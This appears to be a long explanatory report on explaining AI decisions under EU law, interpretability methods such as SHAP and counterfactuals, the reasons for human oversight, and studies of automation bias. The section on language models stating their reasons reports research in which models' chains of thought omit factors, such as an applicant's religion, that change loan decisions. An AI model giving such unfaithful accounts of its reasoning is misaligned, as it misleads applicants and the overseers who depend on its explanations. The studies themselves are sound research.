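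Lawyers disagree about how much Article 86 adds. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that its effect will be limited because the data protection regulation already contains a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law provides the same right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

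People have to ask for the explanation, so they first need to know that AI was involved. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell them. Hospes and colleagues recommend reading this duty broadly, so that deployers also mention the right to an explanation. They also suggest applying the one-month deadline from data protection law, since Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer.

It is also unclear when the right in Article 86 will have practical effect. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the 2026 postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which would leave out Article 86, in Chapter IX. But the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1, so Article 86 may have little to apply to before December 2027.

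### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to explain an output is to use a model that people can read. The bank's scorecard gives one point for every 1,000 euros of annual income and two for each full year in the current job, and subtracts three for each missed payment. The cleaner earns 24,000 euros a year, has been in her job for three years and has missed one payment, so her score is 24 + 6 − 3 = 27.

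Anyone can check this sum, and the explanation is exact because it is the model itself. The scorecard also makes the bank's rule easy to criticise. The cleaner could ask why one missed payment counts as much as 3,000 euros of income. But the scorecard cannot show whether she really missed a payment or whether the weights are fair. Nor does a simple form guarantee a readable model, since nobody could take in a scorecard with 400 lines. (Whether readable models are less accurate is a separate dispute.)

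### Scores for each input's influence

If the bank uses a model that is too complex to interpret directly, it can estimate how much each input influenced the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known tools for this, LIME and SHAP, as simple models meant to predict how a complex model behaves on cases similar to the one being explained.

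LIME generates many slightly altered copies of the cleaner's application, runs them through the bank's model, and fits a simple formula to the results. The copies closest to her real application count most. The weights in the formula are the influence scores, and they hold only for applications similar to hers.

SHAP starts from a reference, such as a typical applicant, and divides the difference between that applicant's output and the cleaner's among the inputs. Suppose the model gives a typical applicant a 90% chance of repaying and the cleaner 70%. With her income and a typical payment record the figure is 85%, and with her missed payment and a typical income it is 88%. The calculation then goes as follows:

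1. Start with the typical applicant and put in the cleaner's income first. The figure falls by 5 points, and adding the missed payment takes off another 15.
2. Start again and put in the missed payment first. The figure falls by 2 points, and adding her income takes off another 18.
3. Average the two orders. Income accounts for 11.5 points and the missed payment for 8.5, which together make up the 20-point difference.

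Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice the software usually estimates the average.

A loan officer can use these scores to decide which entries to check first, and a developer can use them to spot a model that relies on something odd. But the scores don't show how entries interact. Low income and a missed payment take off a total of 7 points when each occurs alone but 20 when they occur together, and nobody could tell this from their scores of 11.5 and 8.5. The scores also depend on the reference. If the bank compared the cleaner with other cleaners, her income would account for almost nothing, although neither the model nor her application had changed. She also couldn't work out from the scores how much more she would have to earn to get the loan.

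### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what change would have reversed a decision. For example, a bank might say, "We would have granted the loan if your income had been 3,000 euros higher." To find such an explanation, the bank makes small changes to an input and reruns the application until it finds the smallest change that reverses the decision. It can do this without examining the model's inner workings.

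*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains the two usual criteria for counterfactuals. A counterfactual is valid if the change reverses the model's output, and minimal if no smaller change would. For the cleaner, an extra 3,000 euros meets both criteria. An extra 30,000 euros is valid, but she would learn almost nothing from it about where the limit lies. An extra 1,000 euros is invalid because it would not reverse the output.

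Even a valid and minimal counterfactual can mislead by what it leaves out. Without the missed payment, the cleaner would also have scored 30. If the bank mentions only her income, she may look for extra shifts when she should be disputing the payment record. The bank cannot avoid this by choosing the smaller change, because it would first have to decide whether 3,000 euros is a smaller change than one missed payment. The counterfactual may also no longer hold by the time she earns more, because the bank may have changed its model.

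According to the ICO, knowing the reasons for a decision can help people challenge it or change their behaviour to get a better result next time. Counterfactuals about income, which tell people what income would have changed the decision, help with changing behaviour. A cleaner with a wrong entry in her file needs to challenge the decision, so the bank should also show her the data.

### When language models state their reasons

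Because a language model can produce an explanation in fluent sentences, people may ask it directly why it refused the cleaner. Many models also generate a chain of thought, a text that works through the problem before the answer. Researchers call such a text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide on loans, job interviews and university admissions. They compared pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion, to find differences that changed decisions without appearing as a reason in the chain of thought. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

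In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. One answer described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, while the other described them as outweighed by good credit. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, approved applicants with proficient English 4.8 points more often, generally without citing their proficiency. That could matter to applicants who write in a second language.

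Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, and leave it to others to judge which shifts are wrong. About a third of the effects they report have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the individual results. When they tested their method on biases they had planted, it found 85% of the hidden ones and flagged none that the model stated openly.

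Other tests plant a hint to the answer in the question and check whether the model mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several of these tests, in which models frequently used the hint but left it out of their reasoning. The paper also cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. This is only partly reassuring for loans, because an applicant's name can influence a model without any written reasoning, even if the model may need to work out the ratio of debt to income in writing.

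Training models to reason may help less than hoped. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that comparison used only one kind of hint. On loan applications, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unmentioned biases in a reasoning model and a related model without reasoning training.

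Mayne and colleagues make the best case for stated reasons. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, concerning matters such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted the answer to the second case in each pair, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

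(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it adds 6 of the 20 missing percentage points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations of themselves also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, so these self-explanations seem to contain some self-knowledge.

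But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

These results are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. An explanation that mentions income and debts lets an observer predict most loan decisions, even if it omits a religious preference that shifts 37 decisions in 1,000. A loan officer can therefore learn a model's main criteria from its stated reasons, but those reasons cannot rule out discrimination, so a regulator has to test pairs of applications. Both groups tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

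Language models are particularly bad at producing their own counterfactuals. In the 2025 study, Mayne and colleagues first recorded seven models' predictions for every combination of a few inputs, so they knew which changes would reverse an answer. OpenAI's o3 always proposed a change that worked, but overshot by between 16% and 50% of the range of the data. It often described the largest house in the dataset when asked what would make a house worth more than 1.5 million dollars. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that was too small to reverse the answer. In the test on income, the share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%.

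A bank that asked its language model what the cleaner should change might therefore tell her to earn 30,000 euros more when a smaller raise would be enough, or 1,000 more when that would be too little. It can catch the first error by trying smaller changes, and the second by running the changed application through the model separately. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical input, so the bank should also run each version several times. If the cleaner's original application sometimes passes, that gives her a stronger objection to the refusal than anything in the model's stated reasons.

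## The reasons given for human oversight

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) finds that policymakers rarely say what job they want the human to do. An official who clears 140 files a day and one who spends an hour with a single applicant both count as human involvement, but they do very different jobs. Unless the job is specified, nobody can tell whether adding a person has helped.

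Five reasons come up repeatedly in the guidelines and advisory reports, and in the academic work around them:

- People catch errors that machines miss.
- Only people can bear responsibility.
- A verdict from a machine alone offends a person's dignity.
- Someone who objects to a decision needs a person who can hear the case and change the result.
- Human involvement makes decisions legitimate.

One document may rely on several of these at once, but they rest on different premises.

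### People catch errors that machines miss

The European Commission used this argument in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Green reports that the Commission called human oversight, together with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce AI's risks to safety and fundamental rights. The EDPS gives the example of a driver who, when road markings are missing, damaged or deliberately altered, can handle a situation that the car's designers did not foresee, if there is time to react.

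The argument needs four premises:

1. Software makes some mistakes that harm people.
2. A person can recognise some of these mistakes, because people know or can find out things that the software does not.
3. The person can correct them in time.
4. The person's own mistaken corrections do less harm than the good ones prevent.

The fourth premise, that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, usually goes unstated. Suppose the rent office's software refuses 2,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and officials review every refusal. They reverse 120 of the wrong refusals, leaving 80. If they also reverse 5% of the 1,800 correct refusals, they add 90 errors, and the total falls from 200 to 170. If they reverse 10%, they add 180, and the total rises to 260.

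Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, bases his main objection on this possibility. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq accepts that the case is troubling, but thinks we should ask how many wrong decisions the whole system produces rather than focus on one person. An official who corrects an error like Taylor's may also approve people who do not qualify. Whether officials do more good than harm is an empirical question, and the experimental results Green reviews are not encouraging.

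One reply is that some errors do more harm than others. If a wrongful refusal counts twice as much as a wrongful approval, the harm in the example falls from 400 units to 340, even though the number of errors rises to 260. This reply only partly works because, as Huq notes, a benefit paid to the wrong person may be money that a needy person does not get.

A better reply is that officials are most useful when they have information that the software lacks, such as when the cleaner tells an official about the false register entry. Huq recognises that flawed records in an otherwise accurate database cause such mistakes. He would rather correct the data or redesign the system than fix decisions one at a time, since individual fixes can leave the fault in place and even delay a general solution. But the office has to learn of the fault first, and Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to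 diagnose it. The argument therefore supports having a person who can look beyond the file and report what they find, but gives much less support to having one who rereads the same data the software used.

### Only people can be responsible

The German Ethics Council starts from what it means to have reason and distinguishes two kinds. Theoretical reason aims at knowledge, and practical reason at a coherent and responsible way of acting that lets a person lead a fulfilling life. When the cleaner tells an official that the former tenant moved out in March, the official uses theoretical reason to judge whether this is true and practical reason to decide whether he should refuse her while it remains in doubt.

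The council argues that software lacks three things that judgement requires: interpretive understanding, intentionality (having aims and meaning something) and reference to a reality beyond language. Software seems to come close to theoretical reason because it processes information, draws inferences and follows rules. It can store "moved out in March" and calculate with it, but on this view it does not understand that a man has left a flat.

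The council considers practical reason even more demanding and lists eight abilities it requires, including understanding moral terms, feeling empathy, weighing conflicting values, reflecting on rules, justifying a moral judgement and controlling one's impulses well enough to act on that judgement. A program might imitate one or two of these, but in the council's view they work only together, in a being with a body, a life history and a place in a society.

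The step from reason to responsibility runs as follows:

1. Only someone who acts intentionally, for reasons, can be morally responsible.
2. Acting in this way takes theoretical and practical reason.
3. Software has neither.
4. Someone must be responsible for a decision that seriously affects a person.
5. So a person must make the decision.

The best-known challenge to the third premise is functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing other states and behaviour. Pain, for example, is whatever state injury typically causes and makes someone cry out and withdraw. If only the role matters, a computer could have mental states without a brain.

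The German Ethics Council rejects this on three grounds. The first is that mental states have a felt quality, which outward behaviour does not reveal. The second is that human thinking depends on having a body and living among other people. The third comes from John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person in a sealed room answers questions in Chinese by following precise instructions. The answers are good, but the person does not know Chinese. The council concludes that the knowledge belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.

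Functionalists usually reply that the person is only one component and that the room as a whole may understand. The council does not settle that dispute. It says flatly that software has neither kind of reason, but elsewhere limits the claim to systems that exist "to date, at least". Better performance alone would not refute the claim, because the council holds that even a perfect simulation of thought would not guarantee understanding.

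The cleaner cannot sue the rent software, and nobody can discipline it or make it pay compensation, whatever goes on inside it. The argument therefore does not depend on most of this philosophy. The council describes responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, to whom, before whom, for what and under which norm. In the cleaner's case, an official could be responsible to her, before a court, for the refusal, under the benefits law. Even if functionalism is true, software cannot be the responsible party unless the law gives it legal standing it now lacks.

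The last step is the weak one. A person may be responsible for a decision without having made it, so the fourth premise requires only that someone answer for the refusal. Showing that this person must be an official who decided the claim requires a further argument.

#### When the nearest person takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, shows that demanding a responsible person can put the blame for an automated system's failure on the person nearest to it, although that person had little control over the system. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

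One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped its stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had begun to replace the sensors on this model, but not yet on this plane.

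The certification rules help explain why the blame fell where it did. Under the American rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. So if the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot can be found to have failed. A rent office could create the same situation by checking only whether the software calculated correctly and whether the caseworker had an override button. If the cleaner were wrongly refused, the caseworker would then be at fault by elimination.

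Crootof and colleagues describe a similar outcome after the destroyer USS John McCain hit another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died. The navigation system let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it, and showed in very small type which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the system for its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to how each arrangement works.

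The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that, unlike in her other cases, the technician had no way of knowing about the fault, and the public heard of it only after months of investigation. She expects crumple zones mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident.

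The German Ethics Council can answer that Elish's cases do not meet its demand for a person who is both able and obliged to take responsibility. The pilots were obliged to take responsibility but were hardly able to in those four minutes. This answer is fair, but it moves responsibility away from the person nearest to the system. At the rent office, some of it would fall on the provider that designed the screen and the manager who set the time limit.

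### Being judged by a machine alone

Some people would object to an automatic refusal even if it were correct, because they believe everyone is entitled to have their case considered on its own merits. Software classifies people by patterns in other people's cases, so on this view someone assessed only by software has not received that consideration, which is wrong in itself.

According to Green, policymakers often appeal to dignity when they call for human oversight. The German Ethics Council applies this idea to social services, where it fears that software will replace conversations between officials and applicants. People may need those conversations to feel that they can do something about their situation, and without them even material help may have little lasting effect. The council mentions an Austrian system that predicted unemployed people's chances of finding work and was criticized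 for putting fiscal goals ahead of each person's needs.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the ideal that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. A statistical model would struggle to do this because its answer to a new case comes from what it learned on old ones. If a cleaner's nephew sleeps at her flat four nights a week while his mother is in hospital, a model's output would reflect how officials classified similar sleeping arrangements, whereas an official can ask what the household rule is for and whether it was meant to cover a boy in this position.

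Huq doubts that the need to treat people as individuals justifies a general right to a human decision. People generalise too, and he thinks even good judgement often depends on it. An official who assumes that relatives who stay over usually contribute to the rent has not treated the tenant as an individual either. Software can take account of every relevant fact that is reasonably available.

Huq also questions whether a human decision is more dignified than a machine's. An applicant for benefits may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her quickly and perhaps dislikes her. Some people would rather deal with an impersonal machine, and Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He suspects that the wish for a human official may be a matter of taste that the next generation may not share.

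Huq finds one difference between evidence about an individual and evidence about a group. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably believe that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees the blue screen believes the same. If the screen had been red, the friend would have noticed and the owner would not, so only the friend's belief depends on what the screen shows at that moment.

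Likewise, if nine in ten pairs of adults registered at one address share a household, the software can reasonably infer that the cleaner shares hers with the other tenant. It would infer the same if the other tenant had moved out, which a telephone call would reveal. Huq thinks this limitation matters when the state makes findings about the past to blame or deter people, and much less when it makes predictions. The limitation is also a reason to get better evidence, which the office could in principle give to software as well as to an official.

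Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguing for machine decisions by pointing to human failings. They say this argument overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Their objection shifts the focus away from how many mistakes humans and machines make.

Huq and Binns disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, but he also holds that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component. Binns defends human judgement where a case needs individual assessment. They still differ on how much of an office's work calls for such judgement. Huq counts welfare decisions among those that machines can plausibly make, and he is surely right about adding up twelve months of wages. Deciding whether a nephew belongs to a claimant's household seems more likely to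 need the human judgement that Binns defends.

### Someone who can hear the case

The cleaner may be the only person who knows that the former tenant has gone. That knowledge helps her only if she can reach someone who can understand what she says, judge whether it matters and change the decision. Software that accepts only register data and payslips can do none of this, which is the argument for requiring a person she can turn to.

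The German Ethics Council wants to keep the right to inspect and object to official decisions effective when authorities use algorithms, which it says may require new procedures and institutions. Recent proposals in the United States relied mostly on rules for systems as a whole. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that individuals there should also have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process.

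*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes a Nevada plan for an AI tool to read the transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review and sign. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Claimants would still speak at a hearing, but the hearing could lose its value because a referee could hardly read the transcript in five minutes. The plan also provided for an investigation whenever the referee disagreed with the tool, while the quoted description mentions none for agreement.

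Huq raises two objections to appeals. First, whether people appeal depends on their money, education and confidence as well as the strength of their case, and some will lie. He imagines an undeserving Elizabeth Taylor alongside the deserving Catherine, and doubts that a reviewer can tell them apart cheaply. Second, he points out that many benefit rules specify exactly which facts count, so an applicant who raised other facts would gain nothing, whoever heard her.

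The second objection does not apply to the cleaner, because the office is wrong about who lives in her household, which is one of the facts that count. The first objection is more serious. It is a reason to make appeals easier for people with little money or education, for example by letting them object by telephone, and to give reviewers enough time to check what they hear.

Individual cases can also have wider effects. Sales (2025), a British judge, argued in a lecture that no single mechanism is enough to control automated decisions. He expects judicial review to fill gaps between regulatory regimes and to offer some guidance in advance as well as remedies afterwards. If the cleaner won her case because the office had relied on an unchecked register entry, the office would have reason to check such entries for everybody.

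Since Huq wrote, software has become much better at reading free text. A language model could now read the cleaner's letter, ask for the tenant's new address and revise the result. This weakens the claim that only a person can understand the cleaner. But the model does not give her a person who has the authority to overrule the office, or whom a court could order to do so.

### Human involvement makes decisions legitimate

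A public authority has power over people who cannot go elsewhere, so it should use that power in a way they have reason to accept. If people accept decisions more readily when an official has taken part, involving officials makes the authority's decisions more legitimate.

According to the German Ethics Council, many people experience state power directly through public administration, and democracy depends on their seeing that administration as legitimate. The Council contrasts this with an "algocracy", in which software rules over people. Green adds that agencies owe their legitimacy partly to expertise and flexibility, which rigid rules can undermine, and that people tend to see algorithms' decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones. Some research links being heard by an official with obeying the law afterwards, though Huq notes that others have challenged this research.

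But people can accept a decision without having good reason to. Huq mentions that the city of Flint, under pressure from residents, dropped software that found defective water pipes and returned to a human method that found far fewer. Green has the opposite worry, that an agency can use an official's signature to reassure the public and win acceptance for a faulty system. The more the signature reassures people, the less they will ask about the system.

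Public attitudes may also change. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the grounds advocates have used to justify new human rights, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may in time prefer governmental decisions by AI. A right based partly on their present preference for human decisions would then lose part of its justification.

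Laux has proposed a different basis for trust. Overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, so he would design oversight on the assumption that they will sometimes fail. Democracies already treat people in power this way. They hold elections, divide authority between institutions and let courts review what officials do, rather than rely on anyone's good character.

A rent office that followed this approach might have two people decide difficult claims, move reviewers between teams, plant known errors in their files and publish how many the reviewers found. Applicants would then have grounds for trust even if they knew nothing about the individual official. These checks address Green's worry better than a signature does because they apply to the reviewer as well as the software. They also cost money, and someone has to check that the office carries them out.

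### A different person for each reason

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that policymakers may want a human to play. They do not claim that the list is complete or that every role on it is admirable:

- corrective: putting right errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation
- resilience: taking over or stopping the system in an emergency
- justificatory: giving reasons for decisions
- dignitary: protecting the dignity of the people affected
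- accountability: bearing liability or censure
- stand-in: showing that something has been done, or representing other people and human values
- friction: slowing automated decisions down
- "warm body": preserving human jobs
- interface: helping people deal with the system

Matched to the five reasons, the roles point to different people at the rent office:

| Reason | Main roles | A suitable person | Powers and resources needed |
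|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | corrective, resilience | a caseworker who can make enquiries, or an analyst who studies many files | time, outside information, power to change results or stop the system |
| Responsibility | accountability | the manager who decides how the office uses the software | control over staffing, time limits and suspension |
| Dignity | dignitary | an official who talks to the applicant | discretion to depart from the usual pattern |
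| Contesting a decision | corrective, justificatory | a reviewer who did not take part in the refusal | access to the evidence, power to reverse the decision |
| Legitimacy | justificatory, stand-in | someone who answers to the public | power to publish results and to reject the system |

One person can rarely do all of this. The analyst who notices that the software misreads irregular wages may never meet an applicant. A kind official who explains the refusal in person may protect the cleaner's dignity but miss the mistake in the register. A manager who bought the software and also hears the appeals has a reason to find that it works well.

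Some roles conflict. When a person is there to slow the system down, a manager responsible for paying rent supplements on time would count the resulting delay as a failure.

### A system that errs less than any official

Suppose the rent office's officials get 400 of every 10,000 claims wrong and new software gets only 40 wrong. Suppose the software also has lower error rates for every group of applicants and does better than any official on every measure of fairness, even though these measures can conflict. If officials can override the software, errors rise to 60 because most of their corrections are mistaken.

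The case for having an official check every file fails, because the checks would cause 20 extra wrong decisions each year. Someone still needs to watch the system as a whole, since the figure of 40 is based on past claims. A new benefits law or a fault in the register could raise it next month, and nobody would know unless someone kept comparing results with the facts.

When software makes the decisions, responsibility moves to the manager who chose it, knows its error rate and can withdraw it. The software cannot answer to the 40 people who still receive a wrong decision, but the manager could. An official who insisted on deciding personally would have to answer for the 20 extra errors. The German Ethics Council could still maintain that each refusal needs its own responsible person, but it would have to explain why a person who answers for the refusal afterwards is not enough.

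The appeal to dignity does not depend on accuracy, so the new figures do not refute it. But for a decision about income thresholds, 20 more wrong results seem a lot to accept in exchange for knowing that an official looked at every file. Huq would say that applicants have a better claim to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that has sound data, performs properly and respects due process, privacy and equality.

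For some decisions, though, the experiment is hard to set up, because the office needs to know the right answers to count the software's errors. It can find out whether a tenant moved out in March. But only human judgment can settle whether a family in crisis should keep its child, or whether the household rule ought to cover the nephew, so the office has no answers to check the software against. For these decisions, the claim that software makes fewer errors than any official has no clear meaning, and Binns's argument still applies.

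Of the reasons given for human oversight, the right to contest a decision holds up best. A low error rate does not help the 40 people whose cases the software gets wrong, and some of them have information that the software lacks. Suppose all 40 are wrongful refusals, and 200 people appeal, including 30 of the 40. A reviewer who hears new evidence corrects 25 of these 30 and mistakenly reverses 10 of the 170 correct refusals. The total number of errors falls from 40 to 25. A careless reviewer who mistakenly reversed 30 would raise it to 45, so Huq's warning still applies. But the reviewer, unlike officials who only reread the files, has evidence that was unavailable for the original decision. Even if software learned to weigh that evidence better than any reviewer, applicants would still need someone with the authority to enforce its finding when the office resisted.

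Legitimacy is the least predictable of the reasons for human oversight. If the public came to trust the software more than officials, involving an official in each case would no longer make the decisions more acceptable. People would still have a say in which system the office used. A second system might make only 35 errors but concentrate them on applicants with irregular wages. The German Ethics Council does not think developers alone should choose between such standards of fairness. It wants society to choose through democratic procedures and to reopen the choice as often as necessary.

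## Whether people can do what the guidelines ask

An overseer can err by accepting a bad output or by overturning a good one. Automation bias leads to the first mistake. Green describes two forms of it: people follow incorrect advice despite evidence against it, or they do nothing because the system gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a system's advice even when it is good.

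A remedy that makes people accept fewer wrong recommendations can also make them reject more right ones. Suppose the rent office's software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. The caseworker overturns 40 of the wrong ones and 18 of the 900 right ones, which leaves 60 + 18 = 78 errors. His manager then warns him that the software is unreliable. He now overturns 60 of the wrong recommendations but also 54 of the right ones, and the total rises to 40 + 54 = 94 errors. The warning reduced his automation bias but made the office less accurate. To reduce both kinds of mistake, he would have to get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

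More generally, suppose a system is wrong in a share *q* of yes-or-no cases, and the overseer overturns a share *a* of the wrong outputs and a share *b* of the right ones. Review then reduces errors only if

*q* × *a* > (1 − *q*) × *b*

If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, an overseer corrects more errors than he introduces only if he overturns wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which he overturns right ones. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, he has to overturn wrong outputs at more than 49 times that rate. Many experiments plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it, which measures how often people overturn wrong outputs but not how often they overturn right ones.

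### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

A well-known experiment on automation bias in medicine appeared in the journal *Radiology* in 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the rating. For the first 10 mammograms the suggestion was always correct, and for 12 of the other 40 it was wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating in the following share of cases:

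| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

The effect would probably not be the same size in hospitals. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, points out that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than products in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The table also compares different mammograms, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult ones without a suggestion.

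A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), makes that comparison. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases again with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool missed the cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14. For the cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras recorded that they also fixed their gaze less often on these images.

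This agrees with the 2023 result, but the false alarms had the opposite effect. The readers correctly cleared 21% of the healthy women in those 14 cases without the tool and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' view that readers may dismiss false prompts. A reader can inspect a spot the tool has marked, but has nothing to check when a mark is missing. The study is small, though, and the round with AI always came second, so practice could explain some of the change.

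Neither experiment shows that AI makes screening worse overall. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. It reduced reading work by 44% with no loss of specificity, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory test with planted errors, but the trial compared two ways of organising screening, so it does not show how many of the tool's mistakes the radiologists caught.

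### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. They trained models on the results to predict who would do well.

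In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one of these applicants from each of 12 pairs. They earned money according to how one of the people they chose had performed. One group decided alone. A second saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

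The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also shifted choices against Italians.

The same professionals also ignored much of the systems' advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system, but they earned no more than the group without AI.

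Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Their results seem to show some of both, since the generic system changed whom people chose even though they often rejected its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues also write that people overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. Those preferences did affect the choices, but no more strongly with either system than without one.

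The professionals in the experiment chose strangers to do sums for a few euros, which is very different from hiring a nurse, and they never met the applicants. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they were better than AI at judging an individual's situation, but the experiment gave them little chance to do this. They also said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the AI's recommendations and feedback on whether their past decisions had been right. Without that feedback, a recruiter could overturn good recommendations for years and remain confident in her judgement.

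### Pairs compared with the better of the two

A broader test compares a person working with AI against whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from this analysis in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

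According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a person and an AI working together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. Working together reduced performance on decisions and improved it on creating content. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and those from the last two years showed no overall effect in either direction, so the problem may have been fading.

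The latest figures give little support to that hope. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and consists almost entirely of new studies. They measure differences in standard deviations to compare tasks that are scored differently. Across 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. That shortfall was 0.23 in 2024.

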